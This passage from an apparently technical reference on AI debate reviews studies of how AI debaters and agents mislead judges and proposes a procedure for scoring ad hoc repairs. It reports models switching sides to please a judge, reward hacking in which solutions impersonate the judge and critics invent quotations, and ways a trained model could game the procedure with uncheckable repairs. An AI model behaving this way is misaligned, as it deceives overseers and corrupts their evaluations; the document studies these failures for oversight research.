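
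### Stability and ad hoc rescue

Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend the stability requirement by saying that people should be suspicious of arguments that depend very precisely on many imprecise subclaims. Philosophers are similarly suspicious of theories that survive only with the help of many special assumptions. The two suspicions are alike when a conclusion needs all of those assumptions, because each one then adds 1 to ρ, and a long series of repairs can make the argument measurably more fragile. If Lorentz's derivation of the contraction hypothesis needed all of its eleven or more additional hypotheses, its ρ was at least 11, even if they were all true.

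But stability does not measure whether the assumptions are believable. If one treats their claims as true for the calculation, Holocaust deniers who need three claims to explain away the population figures have an argument with a ρ of 3, which is better than the score for the drug studies. A conspiracy theorist who explains everything by assuming that the authorities lie gets 1, the best possible score. Such arguments are not fragile, so the rules would have to defeat them through the estimator's low probabilities and the judge's verdict. Conversely, a long proof in Lean can have a very high ρ and still be beyond reasonable doubt.

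Stability also doesn't show whether an argument was rescued ad hoc, because ad hoc rescue is a fault in how an argument changed over time, and ρ describes only its structure at one time. A model that mentioned the July roadworks from the start and one that added them only after seeing the survey can end up with the same argument, and so the same ρ.

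## What experiments show about arguing models and their judges

How a model responds to contrary evidence partly determines whether it has rescued its argument ad hoc. Researchers have started to record these responses in models that work on scientific problems. They have also tested whether a model's stated reasons predict its other answers, and what leads judges to pick the wrong side of a debate.

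### Ignoring evidence and explaining it away

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 25,000 runs of AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to work through a task. The tasks came from eight scientific domains. Some mainly involved following a procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying unknown ions in a solution by adding reagents. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B. They ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a hypothesis in response to a refutation in only 26%.

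Those percentages come from 626 traces, not all 25,000 runs. The table gives the share of each model's traces in which a pattern occurred. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments or commitments, then marked the links between them, such as evidence that contradicts a hypothesis. The team counted evidence as ignored if nothing later in the trace drew on it. Three experts reviewed 25 of the traces and agreed with 95.7% of the labels.

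| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent never uses some of the evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Agent revises a hypothesis after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Agent never revises any hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Agent leaves a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Agent keeps the hypothesis and adjusts the tests | 13% | 17% | 4% |

The 68% figure is less bad than it sounds, because one unused result is enough for a trace to count and the labeling rules treated every tool output as evidence, even a list of files. The rate was highest in the procedural tasks, at 82%, and fell to 60% in the tasks that depended most on hypotheses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best overall and revised its hypotheses most often, but it also left evidence unused in the most traces. It tended to make more tool calls than the other models, so it had more results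 to leave unused. An agent also has no reason to revise its first hypothesis if that hypothesis is correct.

Some of the failures are real, though. In one run, the agent had to identify a compound and obtained a list of 20 candidate structures that included the correct one, but it kept guessing structures without consulting the list.

Explaining a result away differs from ignoring it, because an agent that ignores a result never treats it as an objection and so makes no repair. In one of the published traces, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed that a compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated the spectrum that such a compound should have. The simulated spectrum had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured one had a signal from three, so the agent concluded that the compound was not an isopropyl ester. Two messages later, it wrote that simulations "can have errors" and submitted the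 isopropyl ester as its final answer.

Ríos-García and colleagues classify this as a contradiction without repair, because the agent did not revise its hypothesis. But the agent did repair its argument, by giving up the assumption that the simulation was reliable. This was a poor repair, because although a simulation can easily put a signal in slightly the wrong place, the number of hydrogen atoms behind the signal follows from the structure the agent had proposed.

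They describe another pattern, in which the agent keeps its hypothesis and adjusts its tests, as "ad-hoc rescue in the Popperian sense", but they also list it among the productive patterns. Both descriptions can be right, because the pattern includes both a chemist who repeats a failed test with cleaner glassware and one who keeps changing the procedure until it gives the desired result. The coding does not record whether the agent had an independent reason for the change, so it cannot separate a principled defense from an ad hoc rescue.

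All three models are well behind the best current ones, so the percentages may not apply to newer models. The distinction between ignoring a result and explaining it away still matters for debate, because an opponent can force a debater to address evidence by bringing it up again but cannot force it to give a good answer.

### Calculating what the evidence implies

A model that uses evidence badly might be unable to work out what the evidence implies. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested this with invented proteins. They gave a model the initial probability of each of eight protein classes, along with exact rules for how probable each experimental result was for each class. The model chose experiments, saw the results and reported new probabilities, which Filbry and colleagues compared with those given by Bayes' theorem.

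After several experiments, models that had to answer without first reasoning in writing gave the correct class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower, on average, than an ideal Bayesian reasoner did. With reasoning switched on, recent models calculated almost exactly the right probabilities, however many experiments they had seen.

In a harder version, no exact formula was available. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but had no way to run one, and it sometimes reported made-up simulation results. When the team let it execute code, it ran a real simulation and matched the ideal reasoner. A judge should therefore ask for the code or working behind a probability that a model presents as calculated.

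A current reasoning model can evidently do the arithmetic in Strevens's formula. But Filbry and colleagues supplied the probabilities, such as how likely roadworks were in July, and debaters would argue about those. Their game of 20 questions was closer to a debate, because the models had to estimate for themselves how well each answer fitted each animal. Reasoning helped there too, and the best model stayed mostly consistent with its own estimates for about ten questions, although consistent estimates can still be wrong.

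Another of their results affects how a judge should question copies of a model. They asked three models for the probabilities of related future events and checked whether the answers obeyed basic rules, such as that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100%. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the models broke the rules more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one of 30.

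Two fresh copies of a model may therefore contradict each other even if the model is not being deceptive. Before treating a contradiction as a sign of ad hoc rescue, a judge should find out how often copies of the same model disagree on questions where nothing is at stake. Saved copies that share the earlier part of a debate may disagree less, but Filbry and colleagues did not test this.

### How people explain conflicting reports

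People also add assumptions when new information conflicts with what they expected. *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data* (Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado, 2024) repeated an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants read a description of a student, Tom W., based on psychological tests "of uncertain validity". It portrayed him as orderly, self-centered and uninterested in other people. Participants guessed what he was studying, then learned that he was training to teach disabled children and had to explain how this fitted the description.

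Only 8% of participants gave the easiest explanation, that the tests were wrong. Another 75% added an assumption, such as that Tom had had a difficult childhood and wanted to help other children. The other two stories were about a social situation and the physical world. For the physical story, 60% blamed the original report and 35% added an assumption. Across all three stories, 52% of responses from the 119 participants added an assumption.

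In a second experiment, 29 people received pairs of conflicting reports, with clues about each source's credibility. In one pair, an anonymous blog post accused a politician of corruption and a respected news outlet refuted it. Participants could have resolved the conflict by dismissing the less credible source, but in 27% of cases they added an assumption instead. The rate was highest, at 38%, when the second report was more credible. The differences between conditions were not statistically significant, but with so few participants the experiment could have missed a real effect.

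None of these figures is a rate of ad hoc rescue, because the researchers did not judge whether the added assumptions were reasonable. Many probably were. The description of Tom, for example, did not strictly contradict his choice of career, since an orderly person who dislikes company can still become a teacher. The 27% also cannot be compared with the rates for AI agents, which come from different tasks and a different coding scheme. The experiments do suggest that people commonly add assumptions when information conflicts, so a human judge may find it natural when a model does the same and not think to ask for a reason.

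### Whether a model's reasons predict its answers

Suppose a model predicts that a patient has heart disease and gives the patient's age as the decisive reason. If age was decisive, the model should often answer differently about a much younger patient who is otherwise the same. Because the model gave its reason before receiving the second case, its answer to that case tests the reason much as a novel prediction tests a theory.

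The best study of this kind is by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They collected 7,000 pairs of similar yes-or-no questions about matters such as medical diagnoses, people's incomes and moral dilemmas. Outside the moral dilemmas, the questions in a pair differed in at most two features. Each of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered the questions and explained its answers. Five other models then acted as readers. They saw a model's answer to the first question and predicted its answer to the second, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

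gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If readers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so explanations from every model helped. But 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled all five readers into making the wrong prediction.

One of the misleading explanations came from GPT-5.2, in a moral dilemma where a car would kill four men if it continued straight or four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The first answer looks principled by itself because it follows from a general rule that many people accept. Only the swap showed that the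 model did not apply the rule consistently.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The substitutes worked almost as well. For the GPT-5 models, for example, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have information about their own reasoning that outsiders lack. This seems right, but roughly nine-tenths of the benefit came from information that another capable model could have supplied. So an explanation may help a reader while containing little about how that model reached its answer.

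The gains varied by subject, from 43% for questions about diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas. The small gain for moral dilemmas is unfortunate because a judge has few other ways to check an argument about ethics. The models also had no incentive to mislead. A debater with an assigned side does, and it will reach the same conclusion however the question changes. The judge can still test the debater's subsidiary claims, such as a rule about which surveys are reliable, by giving a fresh copy of the debater another case that the rule covers.

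The readers in that study were all models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* cites a parallel project that included human readers, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), and reports that it also found positive results.

Results are less encouraging for behavior that is hard to anticipate. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) searched real conversations for unexpected responses, then edited the prompts to find out what caused them. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code had two inputs named "max" and "min", but the one named "max" did not set the maximum. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors to 1 in 30 attempts.

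They then trained two Qwen models to explain their own unexpected behavior. The explanations helped weak readers predict what the models would do, but misled strong readers by confidently naming changes that often did not matter. Three tools for interpreting a model's internal activity did not help readers.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether a model has an advantage in predicting its own behavior. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own responses and each other's. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own. This appears to conflict with the advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, but Mayne's team studied larger models and used written explanations rather than trained yes-or-no predictions. For debate, the less encouraging results probably deserve more weight, because judges most need help with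 surprising answers.

### Arguing for and against a belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that a debater who believes a wrong answer is not lying, although experiments on debate usually treat the debater with the wrong answer as the liar. They asked four models 300 moral and other contentious questions, repeating and rewording each one, and kept the 145 on which every model's opinion was stable across rewordings. The models then debated both sides of these questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

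All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when GPT-5 compared individual arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it sometimes does in people, but they are unsure whether this is true of AI.

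A simpler explanation for their first result is that the judge may have shared the debaters' opinions, perhaps because the models had similar training. Debaters would then win more often when arguing for their own beliefs because the judge already agreed. The judge tended to choose the same side of a question whoever argued for it, about 85% of the time in debates. The two results could also appear to conflict because different models judged persuasiveness and quality.

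Lipton expected an explanation to get worse when its author has to force it to fit, but GPT-5 rated the arguments that the models did not believe as better. This still matters for detecting ad hoc rescue, because a judge who scores clarity, relevance and quantity of evidence might reward the debater with the harder case to make. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment cannot show whether this would favor false conclusions.

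Debaters that choose their own side may not argue for what they believe. Before some debates, the researchers showed a model a description of a judge who probably disagreed with it, then let the model pick its side. Models often switched to the side the judge would prefer.

### Style and speaking order

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had models debate who committed the crime in four short detective stories with known culprits. One model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect whom many readers had thought guilty. Neither could invent facts. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments using one of four techniques: repeating its opening information to anchor the judge's opinion, adding length, adding jargon or committing logical fallacies. They did this equally often for the true and false sides. Including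 the four original debates, this produced 68 dialogues.

Each of 369 participants read one dialogue and chose a suspect. The rewriting shifted their choices toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for separate techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for added length, but none was statistically significant. Liu and colleagues had kept only rewritten dialogues that swayed at least one of six language models, so a typical manipulation attempt might have less effect. But a model trained to win debates could discover more effective techniques.

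Participants who correctly identified the rewritten side chose it less often than other participants did (48% compared with 63%). Noticing the manipulation may have protected them from it, but they were asked which side had been rewritten after they chose a suspect, and people may be more inclined to call an argument biased once they have rejected it.

Speaking order seemed to matter even more than style. Participants were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, Liu and colleagues kept the order fixed within each story, so they were comparing two stories with two others, and the two in which the true side spoke first may have been easier. Carro and colleagues found the opposite with a model as judge, which usually favored the second speaker.

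Among the 242 participants who explained their choices, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on other things, such as motive or opportunity. Physical evidence may just have happened to point to the culprit in these stories, or more careful readers may have paid more attention to it. Nobody has yet shown that telling judges to look for such evidence makes them more accurate.

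### A few fact checks

A small experiment with Llama models found that letting a judge check a few facts can do harm. The debates concerned three invented worlds, so the judge could not know the facts beforehand. Both debaters had a page-long description of the world. One argued for the correct answer to a question and the other for a wrong one. There were three debates on each of 106 questions, or 318 in total. The judge could ask another model a limited number of questions, and that model had the description and replied "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

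| Fact checks allowed | Judge with 70 billion parameters | Judge with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With one check, the larger judge's wrong decisions rose from 6 to 28. The smaller judge's rose from 59 to 68, which could easily be chance. With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes on a subset of 39 of these debates.

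The larger judge's new mistakes came mostly from misleading replies by the fact-checker. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that one party had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said the party had paid and did not mention a dispute, so the reply should have been "not addressed". The fact-checker answered "no", which made the honest debater look wrong.

About 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes had a different cause. It checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then trusted the rest of the argument. Votsis's example of Zeus and falling bodies relies on the same weakness.

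The experiment left the larger judge little room to improve, because it was already right 98% of the time without any checks, despite knowing nothing about the worlds. The correct answers may also have been recognizable from their wording, since at least some were more detailed than the wrong ones. The debaters were only modestly capable by current standards. A better fact-checker would probably have prevented many of the larger judge's new mistakes but not stopped the smaller judge from checking the wrong things.

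People can also check answers badly. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had 106 people each answer 48 difficult questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question and could then research it online. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. After doing research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the incorrect ones, and the suggestions gave no overall advantage.

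Participants knew that the model was usually right, which may have led them to look for support and stop when they found it. Online research provides evidence from outside the argument, which an independent test requires, but it can expose a bad repair only if the judge looks for evidence against it. In the bus lane example, the judge would need to look for records showing no roadworks on Mill Street, as well as for articles about roadworks in general.

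In an earlier experiment by the same team, GPT-3.5 alone answered 75% of questions correctly, while people who could consult it scored 69%. People who also saw arguments for both possible answers scored 73%, not significantly different from the model's score. Recchia and colleagues caution that they did not test debates with several turns, so their results are not strong evidence against debate itself.

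### The missing experiment

A literature search in December 2026 found no experiment that scores how ad hoc repairs are and compares the scores of repairs defending false claims with those of repairs defending true ones.

Ríos-García and colleagues come closest, because they coded how agents responded to contrary evidence on tasks with known answers. But they focused mostly on how often each pattern occurs, rather than whether it predicts a wrong answer, and their codes do not distinguish good repairs from bad ones. The detective debates and the invented worlds also have known answers, but nobody coded the repairs in them. The detective debates may contain few repairs, since each side gave only one rebuttal and could not introduce new evidence.

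Much of the material for a first test is already public, including the annotated traces from Ríos-García and colleagues, the 68 dialogues from Liu and colleagues, and transcripts of the debates about invented worlds. A researcher could pick out the repairs in these records and score them without knowing which conclusions were correct.

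## A scoring procedure and how to validate it

To score repairs, researchers need a procedure that two people could apply to the same transcript with similar results. The procedure below is original to this reference and combines the philosophers' criteria with the odds rule. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Fix the core claim. Before the argument starts, the judge writes down the claim in words that both sides accept, along with some observations that would count against it.
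2. Log every assumption and every change. For each round, the judge records the objection, the assumption that the arguer gave up and the one that replaced it. A new definition counts as a change, and nobody may edit earlier entries.
3. Ask three questions about each repair. Does it have an independent test? Does accepted knowledge support it? How credible was the abandoned assumption before the objection came up?
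4. Run whatever tests are feasible, after writing down which results would support the repair and which would refute it.
5. Update the odds on the core claim.

The judge can estimate how credible the abandoned assumption was from accepted knowledge, such as how often a supplier has outages. If an independent test gives a result, the judge can then replace the estimate.

If the arguer narrows the core claim partway through, as Lakatos's teacher did with Euler's formula, the judge should record the narrower claim separately and give it its own odds, because evidence for it may not make the original claim any more likely.

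### Two shops with the same three repairs

Suppose a bookshop and a shoe shop each change their website software, and a model at each shop generates an argument that the change cut page-load times. Each model is given the same three objections and makes the same three repairs to its argument. The judge then looks for records that would settle whether each repair is true.

| Objection | Repair | Bookshop | Shoe shop |
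|---|---|---|---|
| Pages loaded more slowly in the week after the release | The company that hosts the shop's images had an outage | The host's log shows a three-day outage | The host has no log for that week |
| Pages in Canada did not get faster | The change had not reached Canada yet | The release log agrees | The release log shows that Canada got the change on the first day |
| An outside speed test found no improvement | The test loaded an old saved copy of the page | The server log shows that it did | The testing company has deleted its records |

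For simplicity, the judge makes the same estimates for every repair. Before the objection, the repair had a 20% chance of being true, whether or not the change works. If the repair is true, the awkward result was bound to happen. If it is false, the result had a 5% chance of happening if the change works and a 50% chance if it doesn't. This gives:

P(result if the change works) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24

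P(result if it doesn't) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60

Each objection therefore multiplies the odds on the core claim by 0.24/0.60, or 0.4. If a record then confirms the repair, the judge multiplies the odds by 2.5, which restores them to their value before the objection. If a record refutes the repair, the judge instead multiplies them by 0.25, leaving them at a tenth of that value. If there is no record, the odds stay at 0.4 times that value.

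Three confirmed repairs would leave the bookshop's claim at even odds, where it started, because they remove the objections without showing that the change works. But the second repair also allows a new prediction. Canada is due to get the change next Monday, and if the change works, pages there should load at least a tenth faster. The judge gives that speedup an 80% chance if the change works and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The prediction comes true, so the judge multiplies the odds by 8.

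| Round | Bookshop, after objection | Bookshop, after checks | Shoe shop, after objection | Shoe shop, after checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 8 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

The bookshop's claim ends with a probability of 89% and the shoe shop's with 1.6%. Neither counting the repairs nor reading them closely would have separated the two models, because both made the same three repairs.

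The judge's guess that each repair had a 20% chance of being true matters only for repairs that nobody could check. An unchecked repair would multiply the odds by 0.19 if the guess were 5%, and by 0.7 if it were 50%. The shoe shop's claim would end between 0.3% and 5%, and the bookshop's at 89% in every case. The other estimates still matter. For example, if a working change had a 20% chance of producing the awkward result without the repair's help, a refuted repair would multiply the odds by 0.4 instead of 0.1.

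A low score doesn't prove that a claim is false, since a shop with no records would end at about 6% even if its change had worked. The judge should try to find out why a record is missing, because a shop that has the log and won't show it deserves more suspicion than one that never kept it. The calculation also treats the three repairs as unrelated, so it would be too harsh if one cause explained two of the objections.

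### Tools that cover some of the steps

Researchers have already automated parts of this procedure for scientific hypotheses. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, present POPPER, a system in which one language model designs tests of a hypothesis and another carries them out by analyzing data. Each test produces a p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least this extreme if there is no real effect. POPPER converts the p-value *p* into an e-value:

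e = κ × p^(κ−1), with κ (kappa) between 0 and 1

POPPER then multiplies the e-values from successive tests. If there is no real effect, each e-value averages at most 1, so the product behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game and has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching 10. POPPER can therefore accept a hypothesis as soon as the product reaches 10 and keep the rate of false acceptances to at most 10%, however many tests it runs.

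In a published example, the hypothesis is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal. The first test gave a p-value of 1, which lowered the total to 0.5. The second gave 0.0088 and raised it to 2.67. The third produced no result, and the fourth gave 0.00047. The reported total of 30.78 was well past the threshold. (It implies that the third test counted as a failure, because the other three alone would give about 61.)

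Huang and colleagues tried POPPER on three collections of hypotheses, one spanning six fields and two about genes. They created false hypotheses by shuffling columns of the data, which destroys any real relationship. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, POPPER accepted 8% to 10% of the false hypotheses and 58% to 64% of the true ones. Nine computational biologists had similar rates on one of the collections but took almost ten times as long. With only nine people, the comparison could easily have missed a difference in rates.

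The guarantee holds only if each test is relevant, meaning it would show no effect whenever the hypothesis is false. POPPER has a model check this before running a test. Without the check, false acceptances on one collection rose from 8% to 34%, because irrelevant findings counted as support, as in the example of Zeus and falling bodies. The model's quality also matters. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false hypotheses in the same collection.

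Despite its name, POPPER is designed to refute the claim that there is no effect, not the hypothesis itself, so each success counts in the hypothesis's favor. This suits checking whether a repair is true, such as whether there was an outage. A judge would also need tests that could count against the core claim.

The nearest existing tool for the log in step 2 is the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) introduces for AI agents doing research. The agent registers each hypothesis with a probability and can change that probability only by attaching evidence. It may mark a hypothesis as supported only at 0.8 or above, and as refuted only at 0.2 or below. Nobody can delete or overwrite an entry, and a refined hypothesis gets a new entry while the original keeps its status.

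Recording an agent's beliefs in a registry makes failed repairs easy to see. In a task about how atoms arrange themselves in a family of crystals, the agent proposed an electronic explanation with a confidence of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 after testing. Its refined version started at 0.58 and fell to 0.18. An agent given the same task in the ordinary way, with a plan but no registry, spent 83% of its recorded steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the second agent had no tool for recording beliefs, and it covers only three runs of each agent. It still suggests that agents won't keep such a record unless asked.

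The protocol's main weakness for debate is that the agent both chooses the probabilities and certifies its own evidence as trustworthy. In a debate, the arguer should not do either. No hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 was overturned, and Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agent may not have tested those hypotheses severely enough. They suggest adding an independent auditor.

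*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) enforces a rule close to Worrall's, that the event which prompted a hypothesis can never validate it alone. The system learns how a simulated environment works. It fixes the criteria for success and failure before each experiment, counts unclear results as neither, and requires support from separate episodes before it acts on a rule. With this system, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 66% of simulated household tasks, compared with 43% when the system had no learned rules. The experiment tested the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the validation rule contributed.

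Tests that the arguer chooses can still mislead. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relationship. Both had to use methods that an epidemiologist could defend, and both succeeded. The first reported that symptom scores fell by 0.045 points for each 10 units of vitamin D (p = 0.0006). The second reported a change of essentially zero (p = 0.855).

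The two results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent reported its result per unit, and for 10 units its margin of error runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. But a judge who saw only one of the analyses would probably misjudge how settled the matter was. Fa and Culjak propose that agents should mainly look for ways a claim could fail, and that a result should count as complete only when it comes with the best attempt to refute it. They argue that such attempts used to take too much work to demand and now take almost none. In a debate, the opponent can make the attempt, provided it has access to the same data.

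### Testing the procedure itself

To validate the procedure, researchers need disputes whose answers they know and the judge does not. They could create these by building test websites, making changes that either do or do not speed up the pages, and keeping complete logs. They could then withhold some logs at random, because if only the dishonest arguers lacked records, the experiment would show only that judges can notice missing records.

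The honest and dishonest arguers should be equally skilled. Using the same model for both is not quite enough, because Carro and colleagues found that models argue more persuasively for what they believe. An invented website largely avoids this problem, because the model has no prior opinion about it. The researchers should also run every dispute with the sides swapped. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) did this in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, a study of evolved debate strategies. Each pair of strategies met four times, so that each argued for both the right and the wrong answer and spoke both first and second.

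The false arguments should include some obfuscated ones. The procedure will probably do badly on these, because an arguer who never faces a specific objection makes no repairs. The researchers should report the results for obfuscated arguments separately, so that success on ordinary cases does not hide the failure. Finding enough examples will be hard. The UK AI Security Institute's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* asks researchers to develop a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could use obfuscated arguments successfully. Barnes and Christiano's published examples are too few to form such a dataset.

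A judge without the procedure provides the baseline. But a judge who follows the procedure also looks at logs, and the logs alone might account for any improvement. The experiment therefore needs at least four conditions:

- the transcript alone
- the transcript and the logs
- the transcript, the logs and a count of the repairs
- the transcript, the logs and the full procedure

The procedure is worth using only if the fourth condition beats the second and third. Each condition needs about 290 disputes to give an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 70% to 80%. The researchers should choose the cutoff for calling an arguer dishonest before they see the results.

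Accuracy alone can mislead because if 90% of the claims are true, a judge who accepts everything is right 90% of the time. *When does debate help a weak judge* instead uses macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect answers. It does so because hearing only one side can make a judge more inclined to agree, and raw accuracy can hide this. Because the procedure produces probabilities, the researchers should also check whether about 80% of the claims it rates at 80% are true.

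The critic's ability matters too. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Validating the procedure with only strong critics could therefore make it look more useful than it would be with weak ones.

### When few arguers are dishonest

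Even a fairly accurate test will mostly flag honest arguers if dishonest ones are rare. Suppose 10% of arguers are dishonest, and the procedure detects 80% of them but also flags 20% of honest arguers by mistake. Out of 1,000 arguers:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Honest | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 flagged arguers, or 31%, are dishonest. Unless the procedure detected more of the dishonest arguers, it would have to flag fewer than 9% of honest ones to raise this share above half.

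In an experiment with assigned sides, half of the arguers are dishonest by design, so with the same detection and false-alarm rates, 80% of those flagged would be dishonest. Someone who assumed the same percentage in everyday use would accuse many honest models. A validation study should therefore report the detection and false-alarm rates, which each user can combine with an estimate of how common dishonesty is in their own setting. These rates may also change between settings, for instance if everyday arguments are longer than those in the experiment.

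A flag is still useful for deciding what to examine next. It raises the chance that an arguer is dishonest from 10% to 31%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to under 3%. A second flag from a check with the same error rates would raise the chance to 64%, but only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Rerunning the same procedure with the same judge wouldn't satisfy that condition. Looking up a record that nobody has consulted yet comes closer.

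### Training models against the score

Developers might want to use a good measure of principled argument as a training reward. The model would then learn to raise its score, which it might do by making better arguments or by making arguments that only look principled.

The shop example suggests some ways to exploit the procedure. A refuted repair multiplies the odds by 0.1, while a repair that nobody can check multiplies them by 0.4. A model defending a false claim would therefore do better with repairs that nobody can check. It could also plant an implausible assumption early and give it up later with little effect on the odds. The judge can guard against this by asking whether the core claim ever needed that assumption. An obfuscated argument may lose nothing, because it may need no repairs. Training could therefore push models toward the kind of false argument that the procedure is least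 able to detect.

Experiments with other checklists show that this concern is realistic. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, using another model to check each answer against a list of criteria for that question. A panel of three stronger models graded the same answers, but their grades were not used in training. With a weak checker, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score leveled off. Among the medical criteria that the checker newly counted as met, the share that all three panel models rejected grew from 39% to 65%.

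A stronger checker reduced this share to between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. Even then, judges who saw no checklist preferred the model's answers from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, because most of the criteria rewarded including something. For repairs, this suggests that "cites an independent test" is a poor criterion, since a model can satisfy it by mentioning a test. "An independent test confirmed the repair" is better, as long as someone other than the arguer reports the result.

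How the judge combines the criteria also matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when a score is a weighted sum, a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by satisfying easier ones, so fluent references to background knowledge could offset a failed test. Odds also allow some compensation, but only in proportion to how much better the core claim explains the evidence than its denial does. For example, the successful prediction about Canada multiplied the bookshop's odds by 8.

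Training against an opponent might prevent some of this. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) provides the best evidence. It describes training a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with rewards from a weaker model that judged the solutions without seeing the reference answers. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and decided whether it was correct. In the debate version, a critic first argued that the solution was wrong, and won whenever the judge agreed. The same model learned to be both solver and critic. A third version, which rewarded correct answers directly, showed how well training could work when the answers are available.

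| Training reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, while in the baseline it fell later in training even as the judge's approval kept rising. Well before the end of training, nearly every baseline solution contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and the judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Stable accuracy is valuable because a developer without the answers would not know when to stop training.

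The critic learned worse behavior. It pointed out real gaps, but it also quibbled over the wording of problems, and by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. Instructing it to be honest made no difference, because it was rewarded for winning. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote at length and won almost every time, which ruined the training. With a weaker judge, it made up quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

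When that weaker judge also heard a rebuttal from the solver, its verdicts improved and the solver's accuracy rose. But the rebuttals were full of bold type, capital letters and accusations. In a blog post about the same results, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they plan to use only the solver's first answer and discard everything after it, so they mostly do not care whether the critic lies. Anyone scoring repairs does have to care, because repairs happen in those later turns. The experiment is good evidence that an opponent can improve first answers, and some evidence that training makes later replies less trustworthy.

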